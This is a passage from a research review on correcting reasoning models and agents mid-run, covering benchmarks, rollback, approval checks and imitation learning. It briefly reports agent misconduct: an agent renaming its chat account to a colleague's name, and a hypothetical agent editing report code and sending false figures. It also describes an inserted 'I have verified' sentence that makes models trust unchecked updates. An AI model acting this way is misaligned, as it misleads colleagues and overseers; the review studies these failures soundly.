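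The main test covered four models and six sets of mathematics problems. The baseline made 32 ordinary attempts at each problem, while UPTURN made 16 attempts and redid those its gate flagged.

| Model | Average accuracy, ordinary attempts | Average accuracy with UPTURN |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 49.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 45.7% | 57.2% |
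| All four | 37.1% | 55.3% |

The 32 attempts make the baseline look stronger than it is, because average accuracy is the share of attempts that are right, and more attempts don't raise it. Someone who needs a single answer could let the gate choose one of the attempts. Measured that way, UPTURN raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, a gain of 11 points instead of 18.

The position of the cut did matter, since learned cuts beat random ones. They also beat a fresh attempt at each flagged problem. A head trained on a different model's failures gave an average gain of 17.2 points, almost as much as the 18.2 from a head trained on the model's own failures.

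### Solutions that ran out of room

The message includes a request to be concise, so UPTURN may help by getting the model to finish within the token limit, without repairing any error. Jeon and colleagues don't report how many failed solutions had hit that limit, but their other measurements suggest that a large share had.

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B used an average of 7,673 tokens per ordinary attempt, just below the limit of 8,192. An average that high means that at most 24% of the attempts ended before token 6,000. Only 32.6% of the attempts were right.

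When the experimenters doubled the limit for three of the models, the accuracy of ordinary attempts rose by more than 20 points. A higher limit changes only the attempts that would have hit the old one. About 66% of attempts failed under the old limit, so roughly 30% or more of those failures needed only a higher limit to succeed. Other failed attempts may also have hit the old limit but would have been wrong even with a higher one.

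UPTURN's advantage shrank as the token limit rose. At 8,192 tokens, it gained between 14 and 30 points on these three models. At twice that limit, it gained about 5 points on the two Qwen3 models and 18 on the DeepSeek model. At three times the original limit, the gain disappeared on the Qwen3 models and was 7 points on the DeepSeek model, whose long solutions often hit the original limit.

The corrections were also short. On the 2024 AIME, UPTURN made about 12.6 corrections per problem and generated about 33,700 more tokens than 16 ordinary attempts did, or about 2,700 tokens per correction. For the DeepSeek model, which gained the most, the new turn opened with an empty thinking section, so the model went straight to writing out a solution.

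The word "concisely" can't explain the whole effect, because an empty user turn also raised accuracy on all three models tested. But a new turn can end a long train of thought regardless of its content. On one geometry problem, the model kept rechecking its work both in the original solution and in a continuation with the message inline. When the same message came in a new turn, the model reached the right answer, 80.

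UPTURN is therefore good evidence that starting a new turn at a well-chosen point helps a model finish within a tight token limit, but much weaker evidence that doing so repairs mistakes. When tokens are plentiful, raising the limit is simpler.

### Stopping at the first invalid action

When a program can simulate a plan, it can locate the first invalid action exactly. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, did this for puzzles such as finding a route through a grid with walls. Language models often plan routes through the walls even when the prompt contains a complete map.

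In their method, the model writes its plan as a series of small calculations, such as a list of the legal moves from a given cell. A simulator carries out the moves from the start and stops at the first illegal one, because no rule defines where a robot is after it moves through a wall. The correction covers only the failed calculation. For example, it might list north and south as the legal moves from cell (3,4), without supplying a route.

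On an 8×8 grid with two rooms, corrections from 60 training problems raised the share of DeepSeek V3's plans that broke no rules from 40% to 89%, and all of these valid plans reached the goal. The best alternative, a majority vote over five plans, produced valid plans 59% of the time and reached the goal 45% of the time. The corrections took up about 2,000 characters. A prompt with 20,000 characters of complete example routes led to success on only 9% of problems.

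The corrections come from training problems and then stay in a fixed prompt, so the method prevents errors in later plans but does not rescue a plan already under way. In a live run, though, the same simulator could be used to find the first invalid action and keep every action before it. A valid action can still be wrong, so for some of the puzzles Kumar and Cohen also correct the first legal move that leads away from the shortest solution. Every action in the revenue run is valid, so a validity check would find nothing.

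### Undoing actions outside the text

An agent's actions remain in effect even when the harness deletes every record of them from the context. Developers have four main ways to deal with this.

| Method | How it works | In the revenue run | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Software saves a state and puts it back on request. | Restores the report's code as it was before step 5 | Covers only what the software saved |
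| Version control | A program records each change to a set of files, so people can reverse one change and keep others. | Reverses the double conversion and keeps any sound edits | Covers only files under its control |
| Compensating action | A new action counteracts an earlier one. | Replaces the false figures from step 7 with correct ones | Others may already have used the false figures |
| Staged commit | The system holds a change until a person or a program approves it. | Holds the figures back until the order counts match the ledger | Later steps can't rely on the change until it goes through |

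Snapshots often cover less than users might expect. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's working folder at every step. The system can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to running programs. It also leaves the folder's version-control records as they are, so it can't restore project history that the agent has rewritten.

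A staged commit is meant to prevent damage rather than repair it. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a pattern in which the agent proposes changes and a separate reviewer or automated check releases them. This works well for the finance database, but less well when the agent needs a response before it can continue, such as a customer's answer to a question.

No method can reverse a message that someone has read. A follow-up can correct it, but the recipient may already have acted on the original. A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment, but the payment may already have caused fees or a missed deadline. Staging can delay a message or a payment, but after releasing it, the system can only compensate for its effects.

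Restoring an earlier state can cause a second payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again. Banks and other services normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generates a new number the second time, so the bank accepts the repeat as a new transaction.

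As a precaution, the harness can create the reference, for example from the run and step numbers, as tianpan.co recommends. The service then returns the original result when it receives the same reference again. After a deliberate rollback, however, the agent may intentionally change the request, for example by correcting the amount. If it sends the new request under the old reference, the service may return the old result. The harness therefore also needs a record of completed outside actions that survives every restore. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that agent frameworks often lack such a record.

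Rollback is rare in research on agents that keep memories over long periods. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that can only revert a stored fact, and reversing an effect on the outside world is even rarer.

### Whether environment-changing steps decide the outcome

If only a few steps change anything outside the context, a supervisor could concentrate on those. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these steps decide success on τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Steps that changed the environment, such as cancelling a booking, made up 14 to 18% of all steps, and the rest mainly gathered information.

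For each kind of action, the researchers compared the number in a run with the number in a successful reference run. They then estimated how much each extra or missing action changed the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Shop, environment-changing | Shop, other | Airline, environment-changing | Airline, other |
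|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

For GPT-5 on airline tasks, one extra or missing action that changes the environment multiplies the odds of success by 0.13. This would lower a 50% chance of success to about 12%, while one extra or missing search would lower it only to 49%.

The difference is large, but much of it comes from how τ-Bench grades runs. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, so an extra cancellation causes failure almost by definition, while an extra search doesn't change the database. The comparison also does little to show where the mistake began. In the revenue run, the edit at step 5 changes the environment, but the agent makes it because of a conclusion it reached at step 3.

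Evidence from other tasks suggests that errors usually start earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a Claude model trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In the larger of their two collections, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first affected the agents' plans or beliefs. The step the model chose was within one step of a human label in 59% of the runs where the researchers could compare them. Steps that change the environment are therefore good places to check an agent, but resuming from them is often too late.

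Cuadron and colleagues built SABER, a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the user to confirm before each action that changes the environment. It also removes old material from the context. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, success rose from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-Thinking gained 10.8 points and GPT-5 gained 1.6, while Claude lost 1.3.

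In a separate test with Qwen3-Thinking on the airline tasks, reminders and confirmations each added about 10 points, and about 20 together. The "user" in these tests was another Claude model with its own instructions, and it answered every request. People are less reliable when they face many approval requests, as Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed. SABER would interrupt them on about one step in six.

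### Restoring the context and the files together

AgentRewind, a system by Zhuang and colleagues, saves an agent's context and its files at the same moments. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and the files to that point and adds the note.

The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement that the work fails, and the agent can try again. A run ends in failure after five consecutive submissions fail at the same requirement. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, including versions of AgentRewind with one part removed.

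| What the system restores after a failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the agent continues from where it is | 62.2% |
| The initial state, with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% |
| An earlier context and earlier files, with a note | 87.8% |
| An earlier context and earlier files, without a note | 51.2% |
| Earlier files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| An earlier context only, with a note | 43.9% |

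Restoring the context alone was worse than restoring nothing. In the revenue run, for example, suppose the harness returns the context to the end of step 2 but leaves the edited code in place. The agent remembers a total of €9.2 million but not editing the code. When it reruns the report, it gets €9.3 million and finds code that applies the exchange rate twice. It now has to explain the discrepancy, and may well conclude that the original programmers caused it.

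Restoring only the files causes the opposite problem. The code is sound again, but the context still contains the conclusion that currency conversion is at fault, along with a report that the fix raised the total. The agent may assume its edit is still in place and build on it, or discover the edit is missing and make it again.

A case that Wang, Wen and colleagues take from an earlier benchmark shows the same danger with a shared system. An agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location over the company chat. It renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else and spends the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would remove its mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would still have the wrong name.

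The result without a note shows that the agent also needs to know why it went back, or it is likely to repeat the mistake. The stopping rule may exaggerate this effect, because repeated failures at the same requirement end the run.

One task shows the advantage of going back partway. The agent had to repair a software library and then build a catalogue of image files without altering them. Six of the files were deliberately damaged. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued from there tried to recreate the damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back but lost its repairs each time, and failed in 26 further attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before it built the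 catalogue, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

The benefit was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. AgentRewind solved 83.1% of them, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting. In all these tests, a reliable program alerted the agent that its work had failed. An agent that has to notice the failure itself, as in the revenue run, might never ask to go back.

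### What to carry back

A note from the abandoned attempt can introduce new errors if it describes a state that no longer exists. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RIR that addresses this. After a rollback, RIR keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out any claim about the current state, which has to come from the restored context. In the revenue run, the note "the report shows €9.3 million" would be false after a rollback to step 2, but "with the exchange rate applied twice, the report showed €9.3 million" would still be true and useful.

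To choose the restore point, RIR uses a language model to mark the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure, then compare summaries of the saved states within it. The aim is to pick the latest state without the obstacle, which preserves as much sound work as possible. For the revenue run, that is the state at the end of step 2.

On simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, RIR succeeded on 76.8% of tasks, compared with 67.9% for an agent without any recovery method. Each half of RIR added little on its own. The success rate was 70.5% when it kept the notes but never restored an earlier state, and 69.4% when it restored states but kept no notes.

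Restoring states more often did not help. GA-Rollback, an older method, went back about three times per task in this test, compared with about once for RIR, and succeeded on only 53.5% of tasks. Vasudev and colleagues' rollbacks, which undid only the latest action, also lowered success in most of their tests.

A rollback can't help if the restored state leads to the same mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined failed runs and found that restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of 95 cases. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. The cases were classified using a model, and nobody reran the tasks to confirm the results. The classifications also assume a restore without a note, the condition in which AgentRewind did worse than simply continuing.

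In the revenue run, going back to the end of step 2 puts the agent just before it reads the log. Without new information, it is as likely to misread the log as it was the first time. A note that the log contains two warnings, or that the orders in pounds are too small to explain the gap, would make a correct reading more likely.

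## Getting the model to act on the correction

A note about the second warning in the log helps only if the agent uses it. That depends on what the note contains, where it appears in the context and when it arrives.

### Changing a problem while the model is reasoning

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a reasoning model receives new information partway through its work.

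1. They took a benchmark problem and altered its details. One original problem gives a triangle with two sides of 8 units and a third side of whole-number length, and asks for the greatest possible perimeter, which is 31. In the altered version the two sides are 10 units, the third is a prime number, and the task is to find the least perimeter, which is 22.

2. The model worked on the altered problem to the end, which showed how long its reasoning trace would be.

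3. The researchers cut the trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and added an update that restored the original problem. Tags around the text marked it as an update.

4. The model continued from there. Only the answer to the original problem counted as correct.

GPT-5 drafted the alterations and updates, and the researchers checked every one. They warned the models in a system prompt that updates might arrive. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2 on easier mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500), the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The models might have remembered answers to the original problems, but when they received the altered versions without an update, they almost never gave those answers.

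Updates lowered accuracy by up to 60%, and late ones did the most damage. After a late update, the model has to change course despite a long trace about the wrong problem. The test is harsher than many real corrections, though, because an update could change several details at once and make most of the earlier work useless. Correcting one wrong line may be easier.

### Doubt, haste and reasoning in the wrong place

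Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures, and it agreed with them on 88% of a sample of 50. When the update came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and continues solving the original problem. In one programming problem, a jury scores each band from 0 to y, and the update changes the lowest score to 1. The model quoted the correction, but then wrote that the problem statement gave the lowest score as 0. This response has some basis, because the problem statement came from the user, while the text contradicting it appeared partway through the model's own reasoning.

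Models also failed when the researchers put them under time pressure instead of giving them new facts. When asked to hurry, some models ended their reasoning almost at once, which the researchers call panic. Panic lowered accuracy by up to 30% on the harder tasks. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME runs interrupted 30% of the way through, but in only 4.6% of those interrupted at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often. In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of 210 possible draws win a prize and that exactly one wins the grand prize, so the chance of the grand prize, given a prize, is 1/115. After the request to hurry, the model wrote 1/105.

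When the researchers forced the thinking section to close, models often continued reasoning in the answer. Stopping early on hard problems produced answers up to ten times the normal length, and in programming tasks the extra reasoning appeared in code comments. Cutting off the reasoning may therefore save a supervisor very little time.

Adding a request for speed to an update made no significant difference to accuracy, so such requests reduced accuracy mainly when the message contained nothing else.

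### A sentence that vouches for the update

The system remedied self-doubt by adding a few sentences in the model's own voice around the update. Before it, the system wrote that the model had received an update from the user. After it, the system wrote "I have verified that the update is provided by the user" and that the model needed to revise its reasoning. A paraphrase worked about equally well, so the effect does not depend on the exact words.

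With this addition, the main models recovered fully on GSM8K and MATH-500. They recovered only part of the loss on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3 remained especially fragile on code. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model stayed below its normal accuracy even with the added text. Getting the model to trust the update was evidently the main obstacle on easy problems. On hard ones, a model that accepts the update still has to work out which parts of its earlier work hold.

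The system wrote the sentence for the model, so the model has not verified anything. Every update in the test was correct, so the results can't show what happens when the same sentence accompanies a false update. Even if the user did send a message, that is not evidence that the user is right.

Continuing after an update usually took fewer tokens than starting again. If an update arrives at the 90% point, restarting brings the total to about 190% of the tokens in a normal attempt, assuming the second attempt is as long as the first. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110%, and its accuracy stayed level however late the update came. The saving is less attractive where accuracy drops, as on AIME, because a model that restarts with the corrected problem has no old reasoning to mislead it.

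A compromise is to start a new round of reasoning and show the model its old trace as notes. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B on 638 pairs of HotpotQA examples where the old trace contradicted the current evidence.

| What the model received | Result when trace and evidence conflicted |
|---|---|
| The old trace, to continue from | Followed the trace in 72.2% of cases |
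| The old trace, with an instruction to check it against the evidence | Followed the trace in 73.6% |
| A new reasoning call, with the old trace as notes that might be wrong | Followed the evidence in 86.6% |

Telling the model to check, and to prefer the evidence, did not help. Having it reason afresh brought accuracy close to the 90.2% it had reached on the same evidence without a stale trace, but roughly doubled the generated text, from 77 to 145 tokens per answer. The traces averaged only 68 tokens, so repeating a long mathematical argument would add far more.

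### The model's turn or the user's turn

Studies disagree about where to put a correction. In the UPTURN tests, Jeon and colleagues found that a message helped in a new user turn but not in the model's own text, while Wu and colleagues got slightly better results in the model's own text. The table also includes the algebra checker built by Elimelech and colleagues, which writes in the model's voice too.

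| | Elimelech and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Two values that should be equal but differ | A general instruction, such as "Resolve this concisely." | A change to the problem, with a sentence vouching for it |
| Preferred place | The model's turn | A new user turn | The model's turn |
| Result in the other place | Not tested | About the same as no message | Slightly worse |
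| Tasks | Symbolic algebra | Competition mathematics, mostly | Mathematics and programming |
| Room to continue | At most three corrections per problem | 8,192 tokens in all, in the main test | Each model's recommended context length |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because both found that unsupported text works better when it comes from the user. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, an update worked better in a user turn than in the model's turn, unless the model's turn also included the vouching sentence. Jeon and colleagues didn't test a vouching sentence, and a general instruction contains no fact to vouch for.

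The content of the message probably explains much of the rest. "Resolve this concisely" contains no information about the problem, so it can help only by changing how the model continues. An update supplies a fact the model needs, so it can work anywhere if the model treats the fact as true. The algebra checker's message requires the least trust, because the model can recalculate both sides of the equation.

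The new user turn also closes the model's thinking section, which helps a model that is short of tokens. Two other methods promote words such as "wait" in the model's own text, and UPTURN's lead over the better one fell from 24 points to 5 when the token limit doubled. Closing the thinking section may harm a model that has just learned that the problem is different, because it still has work to redo.

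Differences between models are part of the explanation. Qwen3 supports only one thinking section per response, and both Qwen3 and Magistral often broke the expected format after a user turn. Scores stayed fairly low even though Wu and colleagues accepted right answers in the wrong format. The advantage of using the model's turn was clearest for Magistral on the easier mathematics. However, both studies used Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation.

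A direct test would use runs in which the model has copied a number wrongly from the problem, since all three kinds of message could apply to that error. The experimenter would cut each run at the same point and compare:

- three messages: the contradiction, the right number, or a general instruction;
- four placements: the model's turn with and without a vouching sentence, and a user turn with and without a new thinking section;
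- two token limits, one tight and one generous.

That makes 24 conditions, plus a control without a message at each limit. If the token limit explains UPTURN's result, the advantage of a user turn for general instructions should disappear when the limit is high. If trust is what matters, the vouching sentence should help the bare number more than the contradiction. If updates are less effective in a user turn because it ends the reasoning, a new thinking section should remove the difference. Some runs should contain no error but include a message that reports one, since a placement that makes models follow correct messages may also make them follow false ones.

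### Correct feedback that doesn't help

A model may still fail to act on a correct message in the right place. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models close to ideal feedback and up to ten chances to use it. They tested three versions of Llama, as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, having been given the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter masked the final answer if the explanation gave it away.

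Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a target, the accuracy a model would have if it used all the valid feedback. After the last round, even the best models were 15 to 25% below the target on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Detailed feedback still helped considerably. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong.

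The clearest sign of resistance came from multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that tries a new one after each rejection will be right by the fourth attempt. Instead, the models often returned to the same one or two choices, even after being told they were wrong.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors Claude still made after ten rounds on four of the nine tasks. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to Claude failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others to flaws in the feedback. Some of these percentages are based on very few questions. For example, the 85.7% to 14.3% split for Claude with extended thinking on GPQA is what six errors to one would give.

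Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause of this resistance and found that it did not depend on how confident the model was in its first answer, how familiar the subject was, or how many steps the solution needed. Different models got stuck on different questions. Making the output more random barely helped. Discarding answers the model had already tried worked better but did not close the gap.

The record of failed attempts remains a possible cause. Every retry included all the previous answers and feedback, and Cheng and colleagues showed that a wrong solution in the context can bias the next one towards it. A comparison in which the model saw only the latest feedback would test this. "Resistance" may be the wrong word for some cases. No model exceeded 20% on a task that required multiplying five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and a model can accept that its product is wrong but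 be unable to work out the right one.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3 Flash used feedback better in the planted-error tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, but those errors were easier.

### When the written reasoning doesn't drive the answer

Editing a reasoning trace changes the answer only if the model relies on the trace. The experiment with stale traces shows that models often do, since Qwen3-14B followed an outdated trace in most cases even when it also had the right evidence.

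In other cases, the written reasoning can't have produced the answer. Wu and colleagues stopped Qwen3-1.7B early on an age problem and forced it to answer. It gave 12, then wrote a step-by-step explanation that correctly arrived at 24. Because the model answered before it wrote the explanation, correcting the explanation could not have changed that answer.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes traces that a strict checker rejects although their answers are right. In one, the model should add 7 to one quantity but adds it to another. Both quantities are zero, so the error doesn't change any later value. A model that followed this trace exactly would also have reached the right answer, so the example is weak evidence that the model ignored its trace. It does show that correcting an invalid line may not change the result.

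*Detection Is Not Enough* describes a way to check whether a trace matches the model's actual procedure. A program changes one number in the question, recalculates the answer using the steps in the trace, and then gives the model the changed question. If the trace multiplies 12 boxes by 5 pens per box, the answer for 15 boxes should be 75 pens. A model that gives another number may have used a different procedure or made a mistake the second time, so one mismatch is only weak evidence that the trace is inaccurate.

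Testing a correction is more practical with an agent, because its next action shows whether the correction worked. If the analyst deletes the false conclusion from step 3 of the revenue run and the agent still opens the conversion code, the edit has failed, regardless of what the trace now contains. The agent may have inferred the same cause again from the log, which is still in its context.

### Obstacles in the software

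Many developers can't insert anything into a model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues left closed models out of their main test because the companies' interfaces don't allow it. They instead tested GPT-5.4 Mini by switching off its internal reasoning and having it write its working in the answer, where they could interrupt it. The same three failures appeared, but the model performed much worse in this mode, so the result is weak evidence about its normal reasoning.

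A supervisor without access to the model's reasoning has to wait for the next request to the model to make a correction. The wait can be long, since GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average to solve a LiveCodeBench problem on the researchers' hardware. If an agent frequently calls tools, the supervisor has more chances to correct it, but each call may also change something that the supervisor then has to undo.

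Adding a correction takes less computation than removing the false statement. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache, and each token's results depend on all the tokens before it. If the context holds 50,000 tokens and someone adds a 30-token message at the end, the model has to process only those 30. If someone changes a word at position 10,000, the model has to recompute the results for the 40,000 tokens after it.

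Gupta and Kumar's *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* corrects the model without inserting text. It monitors one layer of the model for abrupt reversals in its activations. When it detects one, it returns the cache to an earlier point and adds a precomputed adjustment to the activations. This requires full control of the model, and an adjustment computed in advance can't include new information, such as the fact that the import skipped a file.

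When the harness summarises a long run, the summary could reduce "the import skipped a file, so conversion is not the cause" to "investigated the import and currency conversion", which would reopen the question the correction had settled. The harness can guard against this by storing corrections separately and adding them back to the context after each summary.

### Corrections that replace earlier instructions

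A correction often cancels an earlier instruction that remains in the conversation, so the agent has to work out which instructions still apply. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a conversation arrives at its final specification affects the result. For each of five real software changes, they wrote several conversations that ended in the same requirements. One stated the requirements once, while others repeated them, split them across messages, replaced an old rule with a new one, or withdrew a temporary request.

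It would be natural to expect more failures after a revision, but the averages show none.

| How the agent received the requirements | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Stated once | 78.8% |
| Repeated | 75.8% |
| Split across messages | 77.7% |
| Old rule replaced | 81.1% |
| Temporary request withdrawn | 80.3% |

The paper instead emphasises a result from 100 sets of matched runs in which the agent succeeded when it received the requirements once. In 35 of these sets, the agent failed with at least one of the other four versions. In one case, an agent kept the behaviour that the user had explicitly replaced.

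Chance could produce a figure this large. If an agent that has succeeded once has a 90% chance of succeeding on each further attempt, it will fail at least one of four attempts 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The experiment would need four more runs with the requirements stated once to show how many failures come from the history. The agents also saw the whole conversation before they started work, so they didn't have the half-finished code based on the old rule that makes a mid-run correction harder.

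As a remedy, SpecPath proposes a ledger that lists each requirement as active, replaced or cancelled. The agent then plans its work from this ledger. The idea would suit corrections too, but the paper does not test it.

### Accepting a wrong correction

The opposite fault is accepting a wrong correction. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having a simulated user edit the code while an agent was repairing it. Such edits are common. Users made changes in 59% of the real coding sessions that the researchers examined.

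A separate model wrote a small, plausible edit for nearly every task. The edits averaged seven lines. The researchers kept an edit only if it conflicted with the task, meaning that the known correct repair failed its tests with the edit in place. When the agent reached the relevant code, the system tried to apply the edit and sent a message about it, up to three times per run. Nine models each attempted 200 tasks three times under both conditions. The table shows five of the models.

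| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved with wrong user edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The nine models lost an average of 7.7 points, because of the wrong code rather than the interruption. For seven of the models, harmless edits changed the average score by only 0.1 points, while wrong edits lowered it by 7.2. In a smaller test with four models, messages without an edit had no consistent effect, but edits without a message lowered every model's score.

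Tan and colleagues then examined runs that failed on tasks the model had solved alone. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in 17.2% of its failures but replaced it with something else that was wrong in 37.9%. Rejecting a bad correction is therefore not enough to complete the task. In a separate sample, 28% of the runs in which the agent acted against the last edit still failed.

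Leaving a user's code alone is sometimes the right choice. People usually expect their latest change to override an older request, and an agent that reverted every edit would be hard to work with. The benchmark treats the original task as final, but a real user may not. When an edit conflicts with the original task, an agent can ask which one the user wants.

Resistance and deference should be tested together, because a model that accepts every correction scores best when all the feedback is right, and one that rejects every correction scores best when all of it is wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) measures how often input from peers changes a model's answer for better or for worse, and judges a remedy by whether it reduces the harmful changes without losing the beneficial ones. The vouching sentence needs the same test, because it makes a model more likely to accept an update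 without giving it any way to tell whether the update is true.

A correction the agent can check reduces both risks. Suppose the analyst writes that the import skipped a file and asks the agent to compare the order counts before it changes anything. If she is right, the missing orders give the agent a reason to abandon its theory about currency conversion. If she has confused this import with February's, the counts will match, and the agent can tell her so instead of repairing an import that worked.

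## Training a model to recover and to accept correction

A corrector that works on one run at a time has to fix the same kind of mistake again in the next run. Training can change the policy itself so that it recovers better from its own errors or makes better use of corrections. The main difficulty is finding suitable data, because recordings of experts seldom include recoveries.

### Labelling the states the learner reaches

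DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011 to supply the missing examples.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy.
2. In round i, run a mixture of expert and learner. At each step the expert's choice takes effect with probability βᵢ, and the learner's choice otherwise. Usually β₁ is 1, so the first round is a plain recording of the expert.
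3. For every state the run visits, ask the expert what it would do there, and store the state with the expert's answer. This applies even where the learner's action took effect.
4. Add these pairs to D, keeping all the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy on the whole of D.
6. After N rounds, return the policy that did best in validation.

The simplest version uses the expert alone in the first round and the learner alone afterwards.

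Plain imitation keeps the error rate ε low only in the expert's states, so its bound on added cost, T²ε, grows with the square of the number of steps, T. DAgger lowers the error rate in the learner's own states, which changes the bound. If the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task, letting the learner act for one more step changes a single decision. The learner and the expert disagree on that decision with probability ε on average, and a disagreement adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Over all T steps, these changes add at most uTε.

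The improvement therefore depends on how well the expert can recover. A driver can steer back from the verge in a second, but if the error sends the car over a cliff, u may be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. In the revenue run, an expert could easily reverse the edit at step 5, but the finance team has seen the figures from step 7, and nobody can undo that.

The guarantee also requires that some policy available to the learner imitate the expert well on all the collected states together, and that the number of rounds grow roughly in proportion to uT. The expert's share of control, β, must also shrink toward zero. Even when β is only 5%, the expert acts at least once in more than 99% of 100-step runs, so the collected states are not yet the ones the learner would reach alone.

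Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a driving game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. The learner was a linear formula that turned a shrunken image of the screen into a steering command five times a second. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With plain imitation, the kart fell off just as often with more data, because most of the training laps were very similar. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method that mixed several policies at random, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

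In a second game, Super Mario Bros., characters trained by plain imitation often got stuck right against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further away, so its recordings contained no examples of getting free.

The expert in the Mario game was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and choose an action for any position. DAgger is harder for a human expert, who must choose an action for every state the learner visits, including states no competent person would get into. Twenty laps of the kart game require about 20,000 of these choices. The person also has to steer a vehicle that doesn't respond to their steering.

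### When a person takes the wheel

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people label badly under those conditions. Drivers rely on how the vehicle responds to them, so if it obeys only some of their commands, they experience something like a delay and may overcorrect. In the paper's human-gated version of DAgger, the learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, drives back to a safe position and returns control to the learner. Only the person's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data.

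Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Plain imitation led to 1 collision and 6 road departures, ordinary DAgger to 1 of each, and the human-gated version to none. They acknowledge that the test, with only five obstacle layouts, was too small to establish a difference. In simulation, the human-gated version also learned faster and more steadily.

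Takeovers can also train a critic. In one system, the learner consisted of several neural networks, and their disagreement served as a measure of doubt. The system recorded the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, runs that began above this threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that began below it. The method suits only tasks in which a person can recognise danger and react in time.

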